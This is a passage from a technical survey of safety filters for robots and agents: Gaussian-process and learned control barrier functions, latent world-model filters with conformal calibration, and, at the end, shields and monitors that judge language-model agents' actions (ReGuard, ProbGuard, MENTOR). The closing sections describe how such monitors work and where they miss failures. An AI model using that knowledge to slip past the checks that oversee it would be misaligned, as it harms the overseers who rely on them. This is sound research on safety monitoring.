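Now suppose the wall is a boundary that the filter has learned, such as the edge of an area that drivers avoided. *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee, 2022) represents such a barrier with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Given measurements of safety at some states, such as readings from a distance sensor, the process yields a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the barrier's value at every state x.

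Khan and colleagues use μ − σ² as their barrier, the mean minus the variance. The result depends on the units. With a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the barrier is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, which is positive. In centimetres it is 200 − 2,500, which is negative. A designer can compensate with the weights that they allow on the two terms, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids the problem and has a direct meaning as a probability. The barrier is then

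h_k(x) = μ(x) − kσ(x).

The table shows the effect on the robot at 8 metres when the estimated boundary is at 10 metres, the gain is 1 per second and the uncertainty is the same everywhere.

| Standard deviation | k | Speed limit | Limit of approach | Probability that the boundary is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 2.0 m/s | 10.0 m | 50% |
| 0.5 m | 1.645 | 1.18 m/s | 9.18 m | 5% |
| 0.5 m | 3 | 0.5 m/s | 8.5 m | 0.13% |
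| 1.0 m | 3 | −1.0 m/s | 7.0 m | 0.13% |

In the last row h_k is 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot is outside the filter's safe set. The condition then requires h_k to rise, and the filter makes the robot reverse at 1.0 m/s or faster. The probability that the robot has crossed the true boundary is only 2.3 percent. Standing still would also violate the condition, so the filter may back the robot into somebody even though the true boundary is probably two metres ahead.

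The percentages in the table hold for the whole run because only one number is unknown, the position of the boundary. The estimate of a long boundary may be wrong by a different amount in each place. If the robot passes 20 stretches with independent errors, a multiplier of 1.645 is enough for all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Keeping the total risk at 5 percent requires a multiplier of about 2.81, which lowers the speed limit at 8 metres from 1.18 to 0.60 m/s.

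In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) build this requirement into their guarantee. Their barrier depends on a machine's stored energy, which they learn from data. They evaluate the barrier at its lowest value within a credible band that has to contain the true energy function at all states at once. A separate credible set covers errors in the predicted motion. If the band fails with probability at most 3 percent and the other set with probability at most 2 percent, the guarantee fails with probability at most 5 percent. They tested the method on a simulated mass on a spring. A filter with a learned constraint could divide its risk between the constraint and the robot's dynamics in the same way, but it would need a band that contains the true constraint everywhere at once.

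### Uncertainty that changes from place to place

Demonstrations cover some parts of a building better than others, so σ varies with position. The gradient of the barrier is then ∇μ − k∇σ, and the filter has to limit movement into poorly known areas as well as towards the boundary.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 m/s parallel to the learned boundary, 2 metres from its estimated position. σ starts at 0.5 metres and grows by 0.2 metres per metre travelled. With k = 3, the barrier starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.6 per metre, so it reaches 0 after 0.83 metres. A filter that ignored ∇σ would not intervene before then, because the estimated distance stays the same. With the full gradient, the quadratic program immediately slows the robot to 1.32 m/s along the boundary and steers it away at 0.29 m/s.

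Khan and colleagues derive the gradients of the mean and variance in closed form for a common smooth kernel, the function that determines how strongly the values at two states are related. They tested the filter on a small real quadrotor, including flights in which it built up the safe set as it explored. The computing time of an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data multiplies the time by about eight. In *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation*, Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2025) reduce this time with a sparse approximation. They used it to steer a simulated robot arm around a model rabbit and a quadrotor around a real chair.

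New measurements can also move the boundary abruptly. If an update lowers h from 0.5 to −0.2, the robot is outside the safe set even though it always obeyed the barrier condition. The proof that the robot stays inside assumes that h changes smoothly. To avoid such jumps, *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) phases in each new scan of the surroundings, phases out each old one, and adds the resulting rate of change of h to the barrier condition.

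Zarabini and colleagues also guarantee a minimum distance from obstacles without using the posterior variance. If obstacle edges move at up to 0.2 m/s and each scan remains in use for one second, an edge can move 0.2 metres before the scan is replaced. For a required distance of 0.5 metres, the barrier must therefore allow for 0.7 metres. If parts of an obstacle's edge may be 0.1 metres from the nearest scanned point, it must allow for 0.8 metres, plus a margin for smoothing between points. They tested the filter on a simulated wheeled robot with static and moving obstacles.

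The guarantee requires scanned points along the entire edge of every obstacle. Demonstrations by careful drivers provide points on the permitted side of an unwritten boundary, at an unknown distance from it. The same calculation therefore cannot certify a vehicle's distance from a boundary inferred from demonstrations.

### Limited braking

So far we have assumed that the robot can change its velocity instantly, but real motors control acceleration. Let d be the distance to a known wall, v the speed towards it and u the acceleration. If h = d, then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the barrier condition does not directly limit the control. Here h has relative degree two, which means that u first appears in its second derivative.

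A high-order barrier function, as Aali and Liu (2024), in *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, define it, applies the barrier condition repeatedly. Let ζ₁ = ḣ + c₁h, where c₁ is a positive constant. Keeping ζ₁ at or above 0 keeps h from becoming negative. To keep ζ₁ there, the filter requires ζ̇₁ + c₂ζ₁ ≥ 0, which does contain the acceleration. For the wall this gives

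u ≤ c₁c₂d − (c₁ + c₂)v.

With both constants equal to 1, a robot 2 metres from the wall must brake at 1 m/s² or more if it is moving at 1.5 m/s, and at 2 m/s² or more if it is moving at 2 m/s. If the parcel robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², no available control satisfies the condition at 2 m/s, even though full braking would stop the robot in exactly 2 metres.

A barrier that includes the stopping distance avoids this problem. For the parcel robot, that barrier is h = d − v²/2. Its derivative, ḣ = −v − vu, contains the control u. Full braking, u = −1, makes ḣ equal to 0, so some control always satisfies the condition. The set h ≥ 0 is the safe set from the first section.

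An engineer who knows only where the wall is has to derive the set of states from which the system can still avoid it. Constraints inferred from demonstrations tend to mark the states from which failure is inevitable, so a learned boundary may already account for stopping distance if the recordings include speed. If a Gaussian-process barrier depends only on position, the high-order condition also requires second derivatives of the mean and variance, as Khan and colleagues found for their quadrotor. When data are sparse, errors in the boundary's curvature then affect the filter, in addition to errors in its position.

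### From a probability to a second-order cone

Subtracting kσ from the barrier leaves the program quadratic because σ depends on the state and not on the control. If the control's effect is also uncertain, σ depends on the control too, and the program is no longer quadratic.

Suppose the wall is known to be 2 metres away and the robot controls its speed directly again, but its wheels slip and the floor slopes. A commanded speed u produces an actual speed θu + w, where θ and w are independent and normally distributed. The factor θ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 m/s. To satisfy the barrier condition with probability 95 percent, the command must obey

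2 − u − 1.645 √(0.2²u² + 0.3²) ≥ 0.

This gives a limit of 1.34 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for exact dynamics. A faster command both uses up more distance and makes the outcome less certain. The square root is the length of the vector (0.2u, 0.3), so the inequality has the form

‖Au + b‖ ≤ c · u + d,

with new constants A, b, c and d. This is a second-order cone constraint. The controls that satisfy it form a convex set, which means that every mixture of two permitted controls is also permitted, and standard solvers can find the permitted control nearest to the proposal.

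Aali and Liu prove that this works for high-order barriers. They use a Gaussian process to learn one number, the error that an inaccurate model causes in the barrier condition. If the functions α are linear, this error is a linear function of the control plus a term that does not depend on the control. They choose a kernel with the same structure, which makes the posterior mean linear in the control and the variance quadratic. The standard deviation is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on the control, as in the example.

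In a cruise-control simulation, Aali and Liu gave the filter a model of an 825-kilogram car following another that drove at 16 m/s. The simulated car actually weighed 3,300 kilograms, and the one ahead drove at 14 m/s. A filter that used the model uncorrected let the gap fall below the required 30 metres, while the filter with the Gaussian process kept the distance. To collect the 119 data points for the Gaussian process, Aali and Liu first ran the uncorrected filter until the car became unsafe, then repeated the simulation with the growing data set until a run finished safely. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot in use would violate the safety constraint while collecting the data.

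The required gap in that test was known, but the same algebra applies to an uncertain constraint if the barrier h has a Gaussian posterior. The control multiplies the uncertain gradient of h, so the mean of ḣ + γh is linear in the control and its variance is quadratic. A filter could require ḣ + γh to be non-negative with 95 percent probability, which again gives a cone constraint.

But that probability applies at each instant, and a different 5 percent of the possible boundaries may fail each time. Using the lower edge h_k as the barrier gives a stronger guarantee. Because h_k is a known function, with exact dynamics the filter keeps the robot where h_k ≥ 0 with certainty. The only remaining risk is that the true barrier lies below h_k somewhere, which the designer has to account for only once.

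### When no control is good enough

Both kinds of program can become infeasible, meaning that no available control satisfies every condition. For example, there is no solution if the filter requires the robot to retreat at 1.0 m/s but the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s.

A cone constraint can be infeasible even for a robot with unlimited speed. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the robot is 0.5 metres past the boundary. Each extra metre per second of commanded retreat raises the expected retreat speed by 1 m/s but raises the safety margin for uncertainty by up to 1.645 × 0.7 = 1.15 m/s, so no retreat is fast enough to satisfy the condition.

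Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, derive a feasibility condition of this kind, which requires the control's estimated effect to be large enough relative to its standard deviation. When the model becomes too uncertain, their method applies a strong enough control in a safe direction, measures the response and updates the model. It also tightens the barrier condition to allow for the time between commands. They prove that the program then remains feasible with high probability and test the method in a cruise-control simulation.

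This solution works because the car's response to its controls is measurable. Such measurements would not settle a doubt about an unwritten rule.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the program break the condition by an amount ε, with a very large penalty for doing so. The program then always has a solution, as long as the proposal can be brought within the motor limits. The discrete-time condition is h(t + 1) ≥ (1 − η)h(t) − ε, where η plays the role of the gain. If ε never exceeds ε_max, the state stays where h ≥ −ε_max/η. With η = 0.5 and ε_max = 0.1 metres, the robot may end up 0.2 metres past the boundary. That could hurt a person standing behind the line, but a rule about loose tiles might leave some room for error.

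### Barriers from demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, were among the first to learn a barrier from recordings of safe behaviour. They assume known dynamics and search for a smooth function that is positive at the recorded states and satisfies the barrier condition there under the expert's controls. To keep the function from being positive everywhere, they surround the recorded states with a layer of sampled states where it must be negative.

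Robey and colleagues prove that the learned function is a valid barrier around the demonstrations if the samples are dense enough. For example, if the barrier condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at every sample, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then the condition holds everywhere within 0.1 of a sample. If each state variable has a range of 10, spacing samples 0.1 apart takes about a million samples for three variables and a trillion for six. They checked all the conditions in a two-dimensional example. For neural networks, computing the exact maximum rate of change is intractable in general, and the only general way they knew of to bound the gradient's maximum rate of change was by sampling after training.

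Using a layer of artificial unsafe states also assumes that safety ends where the data ends. Two later methods choose those states differently but still infer danger from the absence of data. ROCBF labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe, so it needs no additional samples. The in-distribution barrier function, or iDBF, first trains a policy to imitate the expert, then simulates actions that this policy would rarely take and labels the resulting states as unsafe.

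### Using what the expert gave up

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* also uses information about the expert's task. Its method, ICL-CBF, assumes known dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task without regard to safety. It treats the expert's departures from this controller's routes as evidence of a constraint.

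The method alternates between two neural networks, a constraint function c and a barrier B:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation from random starting states. Label each visited state x as unsafe if c(x) is at least a threshold δ, and as safe otherwise.
2. Train B to be positive at the safe states and negative at the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition on recorded steps between safe states.
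3. Use B in a quadratic program to filter the reference controller, and simulate new runs.
4. Train c towards +1 at the states these filtered runs visit and towards −1 at the states the expert visits, then return to the first step.

If the filtered controller still crosses an area that the expert avoids, c rises there. The next barrier keeps the controller out of that area, and its runs become more like the expert's.

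If the filtered runs visit a state r times as often as the expert does, and the network can fit any function, the value of c that minimizes the loss in the fourth step is (r − 1) / (r + 1). A threshold of 0.6 therefore marks a state as unsafe when r is at least 4, and a threshold of 0.3 does so when r is at least about 1.9. Lowering the threshold prohibits states on weaker evidence that the expert avoids them.

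Retraining B in every round is slow, so the researchers also tested a shortcut. Until the last round, the filter tries a grid of controls, discards any that lead to a state c marks as unsafe, and picks the remaining control closest to the reference. They then train B once.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks. A point robot had to pass a circular obstacle, a car with fixed speed had to steer round a square one, a pendulum had to stay within a range of angles and speeds, and a quadrotor had to avoid hitting the ground. The point robot had 150 demonstrations, the car 100 and the quadrotor 60. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal. The ICL-CBF results use the shortcut. The last column gives results for barriers trained the same way with the true safety labels.

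| Task | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With ROCBF, the point robot never collided but rarely reached its goal, because the barrier excluded part of the area that the experts had used. The iDBF barrier failed in 2.8 percent of pendulum runs and 65.7 percent of quadrotor runs. ICL-CBF performed similarly to the barriers trained with true labels on the first three tasks, but on the quadrotor it collided about eleven times as often as they did. Some of that gap came from the shortcut, since the full method reduced quadrotor collisions to 9.3 percent and raised successes to 87.6 percent, with about 25 percent more training time.

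The barrier itself also helped. Filtering the quadrotor's controls with c alone, by checking the next state for each control on a coarse grid, raised collisions to 32.1 percent. A finer grid lowered them to 24.2 percent but took about seven times as long as the quadratic program.

The demonstrations suited the method unusually well because the experts were reference controllers with barrier filters, which departed from the reference only when a barrier required it. The researchers acknowledge that ICL-CBF would also learn a constraint from a detour made for any other reason. Even with these experts, the constraint function learned for the point robot also marked distant areas as unsafe because the demonstrations did not cover them.

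Performance was highly sensitive to δ. The researchers used 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and they suggest testing values between 0 and 1 on validation data. In a simulator with a known obstacle, these tests reveal both collisions and unnecessary detours. When nobody has specified the constraint, held-out demonstrations show only how often the filter blocks an expert. Choosing δ by that measure alone would favour a filter that blocks nothing, so the designer also needs labelled violations.

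### Adding a posterior to a learned barrier

ICL-CBF produces one boundary, with no measure of how well the demonstrations support it. The value of B isn't a probability either, since training only pushes it above or below zero by chosen margins.

A designer could draw sample maps from a posterior over constraints and train a barrier for each. The quadratic program would then contain one linear condition per map. The samples can represent uncertainty that a single Gaussian cannot, such as a boundary that is equally likely to be at 6 metres or 14 metres. With k = 1.645, a filter using a Gaussian with the same mean (10 metres) and standard deviation (4 metres) would keep the robot within 3.4 metres. Two separate barriers would let it drive up to 6 metres, which is safe in both cases.

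If the designer accepts a 5 percent risk, the filter may ignore maps with a total posterior probability of 5 percent, but it has to choose them in advance and keep them fixed. In the previous section's example of one forbidden patch among 20, a filter that chose a new map to ignore at every step could let the robot cross all the patches, even though it would never ignore more than 5 percent at once.

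Training hundreds of barriers takes a lot of compute, and their conditions may conflict even when each is feasible alone, as happens at the end of the corridor with two exits. Training a single B and subtracting a margin from it would take less compute, with the margin set by conformal prediction on the states where people stopped the robot. This could limit the average rate of missed violations but would not give a posterior. The smaller set B ≥ margin would also need a new check, because the robot may be unable to stay inside it even if it could stay inside the original set.

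### What a neural barrier leaves unproved

The proof that a barrier keeps the robot safe requires a suitable control in every state of the set. Training penalises failures only at sampled states, and the average penalty can be low even when the condition fails at a few states. The paper on ICL-CBF notes that neural barriers are easier to design for large systems but lose the guarantee of correctness. Its results show the effect, with the quadrotor colliding in 1.5 percent of runs even when the barrier had learned from true labels.

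A dense enough check like that of Robey and colleagues could close this gap for a system with few state variables. It would prove that the filter keeps the robot inside the learned set, but not that the learned constraint is correct.

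## Filtering actions judged from camera images or text

The barrier functions in the previous section need a state of a few measured numbers, such as a distance and a speed. For some failures, nobody can write down such a state. Suppose the parcel robot has to carry an open bag of loose goods without spilling them. Whether the next turn causes a spill depends on how the bag sags and how the goods have settled in it. A camera image of 128 × 128 pixels with three colour channels captures some of this, but it consists of 49,152 numbers, none of which measures how close the bag is to spilling.

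### A safety value computed from predicted futures

A latent safety filter uses a world model, a group of neural networks that learn from recorded images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier then gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures and positive otherwise. The classifier learns from failure labels on the recorded images, and those labels are the filter's only source of information about the constraint.

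The filter also has to know when a failure is still avoidable. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from z if it does its best to keep the margin high. It satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over actions and z′ is the predicted next latent state. If the margin is 0.8 now, and the best futures after turning left and right have lowest margins of 0.3 and −0.4, then V is 0.3. States with a negative V form the backward reachable tube, at least according to the world model.

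There are far too many latent states to list, so reinforcement learning approximates V. The learner tries out actions inside the world model, which means that the robot spills nothing at this stage. In practice, the training equation includes a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that repeated updates converge:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}.

Training also produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the filter passes the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action.

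Each stage can introduce errors. The encoder may drop a detail that the spill depends on, the classifier may misjudge an image, the predicted next state may be wrong, and reinforcement learning only approximates V. Prediction errors are especially harmful because taking the maximum over actions tends to select actions whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden rectangle. When the model predicted a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped out to a safe place, so a filter that learns from such predictions will permit the drive.

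### Counting the unfamiliar as a failure

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, tries to detect when a prediction is unreliable. It trains several additional networks to predict the next latent state, each starting from different random weights. These networks tend to agree where they have seen plenty of data and to differ where they have seen little. Each outputs a normal distribution, and their disagreement is

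u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. Seo and colleagues use the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is minus the logarithm of the integral of the squared density, because it can be calculated exactly for mixtures of normal distributions.

The subtraction separates ignorance from randomness. Suppose two networks predict the robot's position along a line, with centres 40 centimetres apart. If each gives a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 metre, u is 0.02. The outcome is then hard to predict, but the two predictions largely overlap, and more data would not change them much.

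Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε for u by using conformal prediction on whole runs held out of training. Suppose there are 99 such runs of 100 steps each. For each run, the designer finds the value of u that only 5 steps exceed. The designer then sets ε to the 90th smallest of these 99 values. With probability at least 90 percent, a new run from the same source has at most 5 percent of its steps above ε. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how many unfamiliar transitions it misses, because the calibration runs contain none.

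UNISafe then replaces the margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. Any transition with u above ε now counts as a failure, and the safety value also becomes negative in states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Transitions with high u are treated as failures because the model's forecasts for them are unreliable and may well look safe. As a result, the filter also blocks harmless actions that are missing from the recorded data.

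In one test with the simulated car, everything more than 0.6 metres from the centre line was forbidden, and the 1,000 training runs never went there, so the filter had no examples of failure. It still recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. With ε raised by 0.3, it recognised 43 percent of the unsafe states. It recognised 56 percent when it judged familiarity from the latent state without the action, because wrong predictions often resemble familiar states. However, the test was designed so that everything forbidden was also unfamiliar.

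In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data contained 3,000 successful and failed runs. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is a latent filter without the disagreement term, and "total spread" is a version of UNISafe that does not separate ignorance from randomness.

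| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total spread | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Total spread gave slightly fewer failures than the recommended measure, but the arm often did not finish its task. UNISafe itself still failed in one run out of five. Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. They offer no guarantee for the filter as a whole, and they note that a model can be wrong about familiar transitions too.

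The networks' disagreement measures uncertainty about what will happen, rather than about what is allowed. If the parcel robot's recordings include many crossings of the patch by the lifts, the networks will predict similar images for a crossing, and UNISafe will let the robot cross unless somebody labelled those images as failures. If the recordings include no crossings, UNISafe will block the robot from crossing, whatever the drivers' reason for the detour.

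### A constraint given as a picture

*AnySafe* takes its constraint from a user's image. A user could forbid the patch by photographing the parcel robot standing on it. The filter then has to determine which other situations are similar enough to count as the same failure.

The world model's latent states don't measure similarity well, so the method adds a projector, a network trained on pairs of images with similarity scores. The failure set contains every state whose projection is similar enough to that of the user's image. During training, the learner uses random images from the recordings as constraints, one at a time. It learns a value V(z; c) for any constraint image c, so the filter needs no retraining when the user supplies a new image.

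To calibrate the similarity measure, people label pairs of held-out images as showing the same failure or not, and conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at least a chosen share of the matching pairs meet it. This threshold limits misses, unlike the one in UNISafe. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but the filter applies the threshold to V, which has its own errors.

In simulations with a car, the filter handled 50 constraint images. It wrongly classed 8 percent of the unsafe states as safe, and 48 percent without the projector. A filter trained on one fixed constraint wrongly classed 4 percent as safe. The filter's fallback policy kept the car out of the failure set from 92 percent of 250 safe starting states, compared with 91 percent for the fixed-constraint filter's policy.

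The researchers also calibrated the same filter with labels that put the edge of the failure set at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, so changing the labels changed the distance. Although each average was outside the failure set, 8 to 12 percent of the starting states still led the car into it.

An image of a failure does not show which of its features makes it a failure. The photograph of the robot on the patch also shows the time of day and perhaps somebody waiting for a lift. In the car experiment, the similarity scores depended only on position, so the projector learned to ignore everything else. For the parcel robot, the scores would determine whether the ban covers the floor at all times or only when people are nearby. Any uncertainty about the constraint is then in these labels, and the filter does not record it. The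 method also assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data.

### A margin that follows the observed errors

UNISafe and *AnySafe* fix their thresholds before the robot starts work. If the floor becomes slippery or the light changes, the calibration data no longer match the robot's conditions. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, keeps adjusting the threshold during operation. This method requires predictions whose errors can be observed soon afterwards.

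At each step t, the method sets a margin q_t from the errors observed so far, such that a fraction α_t of them exceed it. It then checks whether the next error also exceeds the margin, writes err_t = 1 if so and 0 if not, and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target rate of misses and λ sets how fast α_t adjusts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and widens the margin, while each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01 and narrows it. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

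The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If M of the first T steps are misses, α_t changes by 0.01T − 0.05M over those steps. It cannot fall far below 0, because once α_t is negative, the margin is infinite and no further miss is possible. If α_t starts at 0.2, M is therefore at most 0.2T + 5. The argument makes no assumption about the source of the errors, so the bound holds even if a slippery floor or an adversary causes them.

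The limit also guarantees very little about any one moment. In a drive of 1,000 steps, it allows 205 misses. If the robot passes close to people during only 50 of those steps, all 50 could be misses. Quiet stretches make this more likely. After 80 steps without a miss, α_t has risen from 0.2 to 1.0, and it can take 25 misses in a row to bring it back to 0. If the filter runs ten times a second, those 25 misses last 2.5 seconds, during which the margin is too small.

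### Adapting to errors in the safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to the learned safety value. Its method, ACoFi, predicts the value of the proposed action and recomputes it when the next image arrives. If the prediction was 3.0 and the recomputed value is 2.2, the error is 0.8. If the recomputed value is higher, the error counts as 0, because only overestimates are dangerous. The filter passes a proposed action only if its predicted value exceeds a small safety threshold by at least the current margin, with a correction for discounting.

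In the long run, the filter then passes an action and the learned value falls below the safety threshold in at most a share α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies only to the learned value, which is not a direct measure of collisions.

The ACoFi experiments also use the learned value to count violations. A simulated car drove to a goal past two obstacles, with random disturbances to its speed and steering that were absent from training. Over roughly 600 steps, the learned value was below the threshold for an average of 17.8 steps without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. Without disturbances, the averages were 15.0, 1.2 and 0, but ACoFi used the fallback about twice as often as the fixed-threshold filter.

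A second simulation had fixed and movable obstacles, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The unfiltered car spent 287 steps in states with an unsafe learned value and reached 5.9 goals per run. Both filters reduced the unsafe steps, but the car also reached far fewer goals. It had 140 unsafe steps and 1.2 goals with the fixed filter, and 20 unsafe steps and 0.8 goals with ACoFi at α = 0.1. With α = 0.4, ACoFi had 44 unsafe steps and 1.3 goals while using the fallback slightly less than the fixed filter did, so the adaptive margin placed the interventions better.

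### Adapting to errors in the world model

Cao and Bansal (2026) argue in *When World Models Lie* that ACoFi's error can stay small even when the world model and value function are both wrong, because the value function was trained on the world model's predictions and can agree with them. UNISafe can fail in a similar way, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

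They demonstrate this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and that car collided too.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter searches all latent states within that radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. In the slippery zone, the distances rose immediately, and the filter steered away in time.

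A second calibration on held-out runs caps the radius, since a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The cap weakens the guarantee. With the settings for the simulated robot arm, the prediction error may exceed the radius in up to 30 percent of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and this bound holds with probability 95 percent. With the looser settings for the real arm, the 30 percent becomes 45 percent and the probability drops to 75 percent.

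Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. They replayed recorded successes and failures under the filters, 480 runs in all. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, their own filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best of the others. In the simulated task, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the world model in this task, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it achieved this by often stalling the arm.

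This method reacts to an error only after it has happened, so it can't protect against the first surprise. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, try to prepare for surprises during training. Their example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without knowing how oily the spatula is. An adversary picks the worst next state from a calibrated set of plausible ones. The set excludes unfamiliar states so that the adversary can't choose impossible accidents. On a real robot arm, the resulting filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

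All these corrections respond to unexpected outcomes. When the robot crosses the forbidden patch by the lifts, nothing unexpected happens, so the margin narrows and the filter becomes more likely to let it cross again.

### Judging a language model's actions from text

Similar filters now exist for language-model agents, which act by writing text, for example to give a steering command, make a purchase or call a booking tool. The filter has to judge the action from a written description of the situation.

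Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the safety value to text almost unchanged. They fine-tune a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each possible action and to propose a safer one when the value is too low. A simulator supplies the dynamics and computes the margin from outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget, so the constraint is exact during training. The uncertainty comes from interpreting the text, because at runtime the model must infer from words alone how close a failure is.

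In a driving simulation, the ReGuard filter took over the steering entirely and reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs. A version with access to the true positions did so in 85 percent. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, did so in 40 percent when prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning. Newer models might do better.

ReGuard almost never blocked an action from which recovery was possible. But it judged 44 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed to be safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. In a shopping test with eight cases, too few to show much, it kept the basket under 50 dollars in seven, the same as GPT-4o with no training for the task and two more than the small model before fine-tuning.

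They also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 55 to 25 percent. When the simulated driver heeded only urgent warnings, failures fell from 68 to 57 percent. In both tests, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre and it only had to word the advice persuasively, so the results measure how well it persuades more than how well it chooses manoeuvres.

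### Predicting an agent's habits

The main uncertainty here is how the agent will behave. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) asks experts to describe the situation with a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and to mark the unsafe combinations. The method then counts how often the agent moves from one combination to another and builds a Markov chain from the frequencies. If the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps that started with the stove off, the estimated probability is 17 percent. The method adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that rare events are not treated as impossible. If three transitions were possible in those 184 steps, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187.

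At runtime, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will avoid the unsafe combinations if it behaves as usual, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the probability for the safest possible behaviour.

In seven simulated driving scenarios, it gave a warning before every collision or traffic rule violation. With a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time across scenarios ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short for a car to use, to 15.8 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, it ranged from 0.8 to 38.7 seconds. The chains came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario. A statistical guarantee would need far more, because small errors in the transition probabilities can grow enormously over a long drive.

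With household agents, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished. The agent can ignore the warning, so only the halting version is strictly a filter. Both versions rely on the experts' list of unsafe combinations without checking it.

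### Translating a manual into a shield

Companies often have rules written in ordinary language. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for agents that follow manuals of such rules when they call software tools. The example is a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat left.

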